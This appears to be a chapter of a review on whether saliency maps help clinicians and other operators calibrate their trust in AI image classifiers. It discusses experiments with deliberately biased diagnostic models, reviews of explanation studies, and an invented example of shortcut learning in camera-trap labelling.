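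### Advice from deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused each patient's respiratory failure.

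Each clinician first judged two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a systematically biased model made the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Another, according to the trial record as Syfrah reproduces it, always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more but made standard predictions for the other two diagnoses. A third was biased in its predictions of COPD.

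The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The changes from this baseline, in percentage points, were:

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

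With the biased models, clinicians who saw maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may therefore have had no effect, or may have prevented up to about two thirds of the loss. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the maps did not mitigate the harm from biased advice.

In the example the University of Michigan describes, the researchers trained a network to predict age and presented its output to the clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. Its map highlighted the bones, which lose density with age, and left the lungs dark. In an interview published in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the team had expected clinicians to notice that such a model was behaving incorrectly and to stop relying on it.

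One possible reason this didn't happen is that the clinician has to connect the highlighted bones with age, and then realise that age is a poor reason for the diagnosis. Jabbour says the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means. A clinician who does all this still has to diagnose the patient unaided, which these clinicians did correctly only 73% of the time.

The results also don't support the idea that maps make wrong advice more convincing. The biased predictions caused the 9.1-point loss that *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites as evidence against explanations, since the loss was larger without maps. Given the confidence interval, the maps probably added less than three points to the loss, if they added anything. However, these maps highlighted the wrong part of the body. A map that highlights a plausible patch of lung beside a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia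 could be more persuasive.

The study was a web survey of clinicians who decide on treatment. Their median age was 34, which is younger than average. The researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might understand the maps better. Radiologists, for instance, look at radiographs all day and might be more suspicious of a map that highlights the spine.

### Rising trust and few tests with wrong advice

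Most studies of clinicians look more favourable to explanations than this one does. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies published up to November 2025. They recorded whether explanations improved various outcomes, counting only studies that had measured the outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
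|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including reliance on wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model had misclassified and counting how often clinicians accepted its answer. Without such cases, a study can't show whether higher trust is justified.

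The counts cover every type of explanation, although 37 of the 51 studies used attribution methods. The two positive safety results came from studies with other designs. In one, clinicians saw similar past cases instead of an overlay on the image, and in the other they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. The study with no effect added coloured saliency maps to the predictions shown to 16 orthopaedists. In one of the two negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even on deliberately misclassified cases. In the other, more detailed explanations made 28 clinicians' breast cancer diagnoses less accurate.

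The 23 positive results for decisions also need careful reading, because some of them compare AI plus explanations with no AI. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. Ud Din and colleagues list the whole six-point rise among their positive effects, although 5.2 points came before the surgeons saw any maps and the other 0.8 were not statistically significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the maps, 31% got worse.

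Many of the studies were also small, with ten clinicians or fewer in 33 of the 51. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in 31 and low in only eight. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues can't be among the 51, because it had more participants than the largest of them, which had 118. If added, it would be the seventh explicit safety test, with several times as many clinicians as any of the other six.

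Results from real clinical work are rarer still. Ud Din and colleagues found four studies in routine or near-routine care. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM maps with an accurate model's predictions while treating patients with suspected COVID-19, and their diagnoses didn't change. Another reported better diagnoses at three centres. A map can't lead physicians to accept wrong advice if they ignore the advice, so the first result may reflect the workflow more than the maps.

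Other reviews also found that researchers measure trust more often than appropriate reliance. Strong and colleagues found 57 studies that measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and six measured calibration; some used more than one approach. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies of explanations and trust. Trust rose in five, did not change in three and depended on the explanation in two.

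### What clinicians do with wrong advice

A larger experiment than the six in the safety count also tested wrong advice. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main analysis because its designers had made the explanations by hand. Hand-made maps are suitable for studying how people respond to a map, though not for measuring how well an attribution method works. An eye-tracking study that the review also mentions found that physicians did not look at saliency maps more when the AI's advice was unsafe, so they may not examine a misplaced map long enough to notice the error.

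*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared saliency maps with written explanations in a simulated clinical setting. Written explanations led to severe overreliance among the participating clinical experts, though they could be helpful when combined with maps. An explanation's usefulness depended strongly on whether its correctness matched that of the advice. A correct-looking explanation helps when the advice is right but hurts when the advice is wrong. This fits both the hope that clinicians notice a bad map and the worry that a good one persuades them to accept wrong advice.

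Some evidence suggests that explanations help people reject wrong advice. Strong and colleagues describe a study that deliberately varied whether the recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than those who saw none. But the whole improvement could have come from accepting more of the correct recommendations, rather than rejecting more of the incorrect ones.

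Rosenbacke and colleagues review an experiment on chemotherapy prescriptions that examined incorrect advice separately. The 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise the incorrect ones. The data were tables, not images, so the result is only indirect evidence about saliency maps.

*User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) describes a study in which radiologists could correct a model's explanations of chest radiographs. For all but one finding, the corrected explanations of wrong predictions did not differ significantly from the model's own, and the paper concludes that the radiologists relied on the explanations too much. But the study may have been too small to detect the changes they made, so it may overstate their reliance.

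Other studies tested only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI was right, to keep the study short, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance. When all the advice is right, participants can get a perfect score by accepting everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe an experiment in which marks on radiographs explained the advice to 117 emergency and internal medicine physicians and 106 radiologists. The physicians became more accurate, but the radiologists did not improve significantly. The title of the experiment's report attributes the benefit to *correct* advice. When the AI is wrong, such marks could easily direct a physician to a harmless shadow instead of a real abnormality.

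*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tests radiographers and students with correct and incorrect AI feedback, and records how often they switched their decisions. The radiographers were more accurate than the students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy was low overall, perhaps because participants used their own devices and saw the images of each examination one at a time. People who can't see an image well have more reason to follow the AI, so a study like this may overstate how much participants would rely on it at work.

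### Why surgeons rated saliency maps low

The clinicians in these studies mostly had time to consider an image. Surgeons need to interpret AI displays while they operate, and Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons which displays they would find useful. The surgeons looked at a still image from an operation on the pituitary gland, in which an AI had outlined the important structures. They then rated five kinds of additional information on a five-point scale:

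| Display | Average rating | Useful for my goals | Shows how accurate the AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty | 4.18 | 3.96 | 4.32 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 | 3.85 | 4.38 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training images | 3.80 | 3.70 | 4.11 |
| Most similar training images | 3.68 | 3.49 | 3.64 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The saliency map had the lowest average, 3.62, which is still above the middle of the scale. The surgeons ranked it fourth of the five displays, not significantly higher than the outlines with no additional information.

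One surgeon pointed out that the saliency map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another objected that it highlighted the most obvious boundaries more than the areas next to them, which are the most dangerous in surgery. Several surgeons liked the certainty map because it showed where they needed to be careful or check with another instrument.

The second objection is to a map that no model produced. Khan and colleagues drew it with an image editor as an illustration. The surgeon's comment is useful evidence of what surgeons want from a display, but not of which parts of an image a real network's map would highlight. It also shows that an expert can draw conclusions about how an AI works from a plausible drawing.

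The colours may have added to the confusion. Dark blue meant high certainty in one display and high saliency in another, where it marked what the model had used, whether or not the model was right. The study measured preferences, not reliance, so it can't show whether surgeons would follow a wrong outline more often with a saliency map than with a certainty map. Certainty maps could also mislead surgeons if a model is confident and wrong.

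### Designs that can separate help from harm

Clinicians might notice misplaced maps and also find plausible ones persuasive. If a study reports only an average, these two effects can cancel out. For example, clinicians might accept 50 of 100 wrong diagnoses when they see no maps. If 30 of the 100 came with a misplaced map, which lowered acceptance to 30%, and the other 70 came with a plausible map, which raised it to 60%, clinicians would accept 9 + 42 = 51 wrong diagnoses. The maps would appear to have almost no effect.

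To separate the effects, researchers need to vary the advice and the map independently:

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No map | Normal acceptance | Normal overreliance |
| Map on a plausible region | Does the map add justified reliance? | Does the map lend authority? |
| Map on an irrelevant region | Do clinicians reject good advice? | Do clinicians notice the problem? |

Jabbour and colleagues compared biased advice with and without misplaced maps, which tests whether clinicians notice the problem. Testing correct advice with misplaced maps matters too, because a clinician who rejects all advice with an odd-looking map would seem vigilant if all the advice tested were wrong. A diagnosis can be right for a bad reason, so that habit would also deprive some patients of a correct diagnosis.

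Another group could see a map unrelated to the model, like the heatmap of conspicuous objects in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. If this map raises acceptance of the AI's advice as much as the real one does, clinicians are responding to the presence of a map rather than the information in it. Researchers should also record each clinician's diagnosis before showing the advice. Otherwise, they can't distinguish clinicians who followed the AI into a mistake from those who would have made the same mistake alone.

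Such an experiment needs many participants. Suppose ten clinicians, the median number in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, each judge five wrong diagnoses with maps and five without. If they accept 40% with maps and 50% without, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{50} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.10,$$

treating all the decisions as independent. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a reduction of about 29 percentage points to an increase of about nine, so the study could not tell a large benefit from a moderate harm.

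## How trust changes over repeated use

Most of the experiments with clinicians took place in one sitting. An operator may work with the same classifier for months, which gives her a chance to learn when it fails. If she compares each saliency map with the correct label once it is known, she may notice that certain kinds of maps often come with wrong labels and start to check those labels more carefully. Her trust would then become calibrated, even if nobody had told her about a shortcut.

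For this to work, three conditions have to hold:

- **She learns the correct answers.** A radiologist may never hear what a patient turned out to have.
- **She sees enough correlation-breaking cases.** Other cases rarely expose a shortcut.
- **The maps look different when the shortcut decides the label.** If every map highlights the background, or every map traces the object, the maps can't tell her which labels to doubt.

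### How many cases it takes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model labels animals in camera-trap photographs as cattle or deer. In the training images, cattle nearly always stood on pasture and deer in woodland, and the model relies on this. It is right for 97% of photographs that fit the pattern but only 20% of those that break it, such as a cow among trees. If 5% of the photographs from a farm break the pattern, the model's accuracy there is

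$$0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.20 \approx 0.93.$$

The probability that an operator sees no correlation-breaking case in her first 15 photographs is $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$. It takes 59 photographs for 95% of operators to see at least one such case. She also can't infer much from a single error, because about 42% of the model's errors occur on ordinary photographs.

Suppose she then moves to a farm where half the photographs break the pattern, and the model's accuracy falls to 58.5%. The level of trust that was right at the first farm is now far too high, but unless someone tells her the correct labels, the model's answers give her little reason to lower it.

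A faithful map could help. Suppose it highlights the background in 90% of photographs that break the correlation and 10% of ordinary ones, and contains no other information about whether the label is right.

| | First farm | Second farm |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that break the pattern | 5% | 50% |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 93% | 58.5% |
| Maps that highlight the background | 14% | 50% |
| Accuracy when the background is highlighted | 72% | 28% |
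| Accuracy when it isn't | 97% | 89% |

In 100 photographs from the first farm, the operator would see about 14 maps that highlight the background, and four of those photographs would have wrong labels. Three of the other 86 would also be labeled wrongly. She could notice this difference in error rates after a few hundred photographs, but would be very unlikely to after 15. She could then label photographs herself when the map highlights the background. If she gets 90% of these right, the accuracy of the final labels rises from 93% to 96% at the first farm and from 58.5% to 90% at the second.

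She would also get a warning from the maps at the second farm before she learned any correct labels there, because the share of maps highlighting the background would rise from 14% to 50%. All of this depends on the assumed difference between the maps, which was almost absent at two of the three sites that Chapagai and colleagues studied.

### Watching a model learn the wrong rule

Two experiments nearly met all three conditions. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) told 17 undergraduates that a 3 × 3 grid of black and white squares is positive if both top corners are white. The students then followed a model that was supposedly learning this rule. In each of three sessions, they saw five grids with the model's answers and the correct ones. The model was wrong about the first three and right about the last two.

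The pictures and answers were the same in every session, but the explanations differed. One session had none. In another, marks on the two most relevant squares settled on the top corners from the fourth picture onwards. In the remaining session, the marks stayed in the wrong places. These are the numbers of students, out of 17, who answered yes to each question:

| Explanations | Does it now classify correctly? | Has it learned the correct rule? | Would you like to test it on ten more pictures? |
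|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Became correct | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Stayed wrong | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The wrong explanations made students doubt the model's answers as well as its rule, even though its last two answers were right. Every student went through all three sessions, so the contrast between the sessions may have made the differences larger.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, avoided this problem by showing each of 106 participants only one version. The participants saw 30 pictures, and the model's accuracy rose from 50% in the first ten to 70% in the next ten and 100% in the last ten. In one group, the marks from the twelfth picture on consistently indicated a wrong rule, that the two squares at the top right must be white, yet the model still got the last ten right. To these participants, the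 model must have looked much like a classifier with a shortcut that hasn't yet been tested on a case that breaks the correlation.

As the model's accuracy rose, people who saw correct explanations or none trusted significantly more that it had learned the correct rule. People who saw the wrong explanations showed no significant increase in this trust, and they also gave the model lower scores on a general trust questionnaire at the end. Correct explanations did not significantly raise these scores compared with no explanations, so explanations affected trust mainly when they revealed a problem.

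This is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn something from explanations that they can't learn from correct answers. But the task was very easy. The participants knew the right rule in advance, and the marks picked out exactly two of nine squares, so nobody had to work out what a highlighted region represented. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped with a husky classifier, whose bias was similarly simple, but not with one trained on ImageNet. The two experiments also measured people's stated beliefs, not which answers they would have accepted.

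### Experts, novices and first impressions

In everyday work, operators usually aren't given the correct answer for each case, so they have to recognise errors themselves. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared people who could recognise errors with people who mostly couldn't. The 116 participants either had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology or knew little or nothing about insects. Everyone saw the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label and a saliency map. Nineteen of the labels were correct. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, while others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, they rated their trust from 1 to 7.

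The novices' trust was high whichever order they saw, and they overestimated the system's accuracy. The experienced participants responded to the errors, but their response depended strongly on the order. Those who began with correct labels started with high trust and lowered it when the errors came. Trust started low among those who began with wrong labels and remained low, although the last 19 labels were all correct. In their comments, only eight of these 27 participants said that their trust had increased, while 11 said that they never trusted the system and five said that their trust had fallen.

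Being able to see errors is therefore necessary for good calibration, but doesn't guarantee it. By the end, both groups of experienced participants had seen the same 40 cases, so a careful count would have given them the same estimate of accuracy. But those who had started with correct labels gave significantly higher estimates. Strong and colleagues describe something similar in medicine, where some studies found that clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the AI was performing within its expected range.

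The saliency maps in the insect study could not have revealed a shortcut. An entomologist drew them to show which parts of each animal she would use to identify it, so they looked sensible even beside wrong labels. The study also had no group without maps, so it doesn't show whether the maps contributed to the novices' excessive trust.

Nourani and colleagues also found that participants tended to consult the explanation when they noticed an error, but not necessarily when they thought the label was right. This habit is a problem when a model relies on shortcuts. The cattle-and-deer model is right 93% of the time at the first farm, so an operator who looks at the map only after an error would skip nearly all the maps. She would also never learn how often the map highlights the background when the label is right, so she couldn't judge whether a highlighted background is a bad sign.

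Non-experts can judge a system well if the task is familiar. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust (2019)*, people saw 15 tweets with a classifier's judgement of whether each was offensive. The classifiers were 97%, 76% or 3% accurate, and came with faithful explanations, unfaithful ones or none. According to Nourani and colleagues, accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and faithful explanations did not lead people to trust a bad classifier. Most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive, which probably explains much of the difference from the insect study.

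*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that both the accuracy stated in advance and the accuracy people observed affected their trust, and that the effect of the stated figure could change depending on what they observed. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Yu and colleagues in which trust tended to rise over a series of trials with systems that were at least 70% accurate, and to fall with less accurate ones.

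In the invented example, trust in the model would therefore rise at the first farm and fall at the second. The operator at the first farm would also come to trust the model more on photographs of cattle in woodland, which it mostly gets wrong, unless they learn separate levels of trust for different kinds of photographs.

### Fifteen skin lesions

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment on calibration with saliency maps. In the experiment, 418 people in the UK, selected to reflect the population by age, sex and region, each judged an AI's assessments of skin lesions in 15 cases. Each case included the image, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score that showed how familiar this kind of image was to the model, and a map made with a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, shown with an expert's outline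 of the lesion.

The researchers gave each participant one of five introductions to the system, with different examples and warnings, and one of five sets of cases that differed in how often the AI was right. Each set included cases where the AI was confidently right, cases where it was confidently wrong, and some where the displays conflicted. In one of these conflicting cases, the melanoma score was 98 and the map overlapped well with the expert's outline, but the reliability score was only 11.

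For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100. The most accurate tenth of participants earned a bonus. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and objective measures of performance, such as the AI's accuracy on the cases the participant had seen.

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved with experience. But only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants had no reliable way to find out which predictions were wrong. They had learned a short rule for recognising melanoma from a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and changes over time, which gave them some basis for judgement, but much less than outcome feedback would have. The result is therefore little evidence about operators who receive that feedback.

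The evidence about change over time is also weak. The researchers could not reliably fit the statistical model for calibration over the 15 cases, so they did not report its results. They did report that trust ratings fell slightly from case to case, but this trend was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions. The average score on the general trust questionnaire was 3.93 out of 5 before the task and 3.89 afterwards.

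The set of cases people saw explained, on average, 30.6% of the variation in how well their trust ratings were calibrated, and the introduction added 3.2%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants seemed to notice differences in the quality of the predictions.

However, the calibration measure could produce this result even if nobody noticed anything. Suppose every participant gives every prediction a rating of 70. If the AI is right in 70% of one set of cases and 50% of another, the ratings are perfectly calibrated on the first set and off by 20 points on the second. The set of cases then explains all the variation in calibration, although everyone responded identically.

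The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%. These figures suggest that the cases affected people's trust, but not that they affected it much more than the introduction did.

Trust ratings averaged 70 and did not differ significantly from the AI's average accuracy on the cases, but Ventura and colleagues suspect that this match may be due to chance. Someone who rated every case at 70 could also look well calibrated without being able to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated so closely (0.87 to 0.93) that participants may not have distinguished between them.

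The study offers only indirect evidence about spurious correlations. The researchers did not plant a shortcut, so there was no known pattern for participants to discover in the maps. Everyone saw the maps, so their effect cannot be separated from that of the scores. Fifteen cases would also have been too few for most people to learn a pattern like the one in the cattle-and-deer example, even with the correct diagnoses. The clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues had even less evidence, since each saw only three biased predictions.

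### Longer studies

Studies over several sessions are rare. *X-ToM (2019)*, which presents a system that adapts its explanations to what a person seems to understand, measured eight people's reliance after every session. Reliance increased significantly after about 2.5 sessions for one part of the system's reasoning and after about 4.5 sessions for two other parts. If this pattern is typical, single-session experiments will miss much of the change. But eight people is a very small sample, and greater reliance isn't always better.

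*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck (2026)* surveyed people in three waves about their general use of AI for solving problems. For difficult problems, the share who used AI rose from 50.0% to 74.0%, while confidence in verifying its answers fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. The paper interprets this as a sign of growing overreliance. People may instead have become more realistic about how well they could check the answers, which would mean their self-knowledge improved even as their reliance became riskier. The study did not involve saliency maps, so it shows only that more experience with AI does not necessarily make people more confident in checking it.

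Medical research has the same gap. Strong and colleagues found that most studies of clinicians working with AI measured short-term task performance, and called for longer studies in real clinical settings. They also note that few studies have examined whether clinicians lose skills when they switch from interpreting images to checking an AI's interpretation. Such a loss would weaken calibration over time, because an operator who gets worse at the task also gets worse at recognising the model's errors.

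### Warnings, practice and judging first

Telling people about a model's limitations is the simplest remedy, but it was associated with higher trust in a study by Ventura and colleagues. Some participants read an introduction warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. They gave predictions an average trust rating of about 73, compared with 67 among people whose introduction had no examples.

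This difference may not come from the warning, because the warning group also saw example predictions. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw a confident and an unconfident prediction but received no warning, and the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. The warning also described a general weakness, so participants could not tell from it which of the 15 predictions to doubt. A warning such as "the model often mistakes cattle in woodland for deer" would be easier to act on, but someone has to discover the shortcut first.

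Another remedy is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the model's. Ventura and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which such measures reduced overreliance and could improve how well people and AI performed together, even when explanations were available.

The invented example shows how this could also help with calibration. Suppose the operator is correct on 90% of all photographs and her errors are independent of the model's.

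| | First farm | Second farm |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and model disagree | 15% | 43% |
| Operator is right when they disagree | 40% | 86% |

When she and the model disagree, she should usually accept its answer at the first farm and keep her own at the second. She can't see directly who is right, but she can tell that something has changed because disagreements have become almost three times as common. Judging first takes more time, though, and a hospital or farm may have bought the model to save that time.

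Operators could also practise on known failures. If, on average, half of 15 practice cases break the correlation, almost every operator will see several that do. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing people both correct and incorrect outputs at the start, though they did not test this. Strong and colleagues report that studies with targeted training on AI tools, explanations and uncertainty found better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices.

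The insect study also shows how practice could backfire. Someone who sees many failures at the start may distrust the model for good, even if such failures make up only 5% of real cases. It would probably help to mix failures with successes, explain what the failures have in common and say how often they occur in real use. In the skin-lesion study, some introductions used predictions the AI was particularly confident about and others used unconfident ones, with no significant difference in trust. These examples did not test practice on failures, because an unconfident prediction isn't necessarily wrong.

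Showing the model's confidence with each label has had mixed results. Nizri and colleagues summarise an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but were not enough to improve the decisions they made with the AI. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on calibration. According to the same summary, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that confidence had little influence on trust, while stated and observed accuracy had more. Confidence scores are also a poor defence against shortcuts, since a shortcut can itself make the model very confident.

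Finally, people can correct the model instead of adjusting their trust in it. Schramowski and colleagues simulated a user who points out features that the model should ignore. The model classified pictures of clothing that had a patch in one corner, whose shade matched the label in the training images but was random in the test images. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections. Adding one altered copy of each training image, with a random shade in the patch, raised it to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%. The simulated user always gave complete and correct feedback, which real operators won't. Nourani and colleagues also note from earlier work that asking people to correct a system can make them trust it less. That loss of trust would be a mistake if the corrections had improved the system.

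### When ratings and decisions diverge

A remedy can change what people do without changing how much trust they report. Nizri and colleagues tested this with forecasts of rain and loan repayment. Each participant saw 20 forecasts, made a decision after each, and then learned what had happened. In the rain task, they said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. They also rated their trust in the model after every forecast.

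The researchers varied how the model presented its probabilities. One version corrected for the tendency, described by prospect theory, to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The theory describes the perceived probability as

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, the value used, a stated probability of 90% feels like about 79%. The corrected version displayed more extreme numbers so that people would perceive a probability closer to the model's calibrated estimate.

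People's decisions followed the corrected forecasts significantly more closely than those of any other version, but trust ratings showed no apparent difference. Even a version whose forecasts were useless, because they were paired with randomly chosen outcomes, did not clearly lower people's ratings. The rain task had only 30 participants per version, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, a researcher looking only at trust ratings would have concluded that the correction did nothing.

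People who follow forecasts more closely also follow the wrong ones more closely, so following them more does not mean relying on them well. To find out whether experience improves reliance on an image classifier, researchers need to compare how often operators accept correct and incorrect labels early on and later. For example, if an operator accepts 95% of correct labels throughout, but accepts 70% of incorrect labels in the first 100 cases and only 40% in the last 100, her reliance has improved, even if she rates her trust in the model 5 out of 7 both times.
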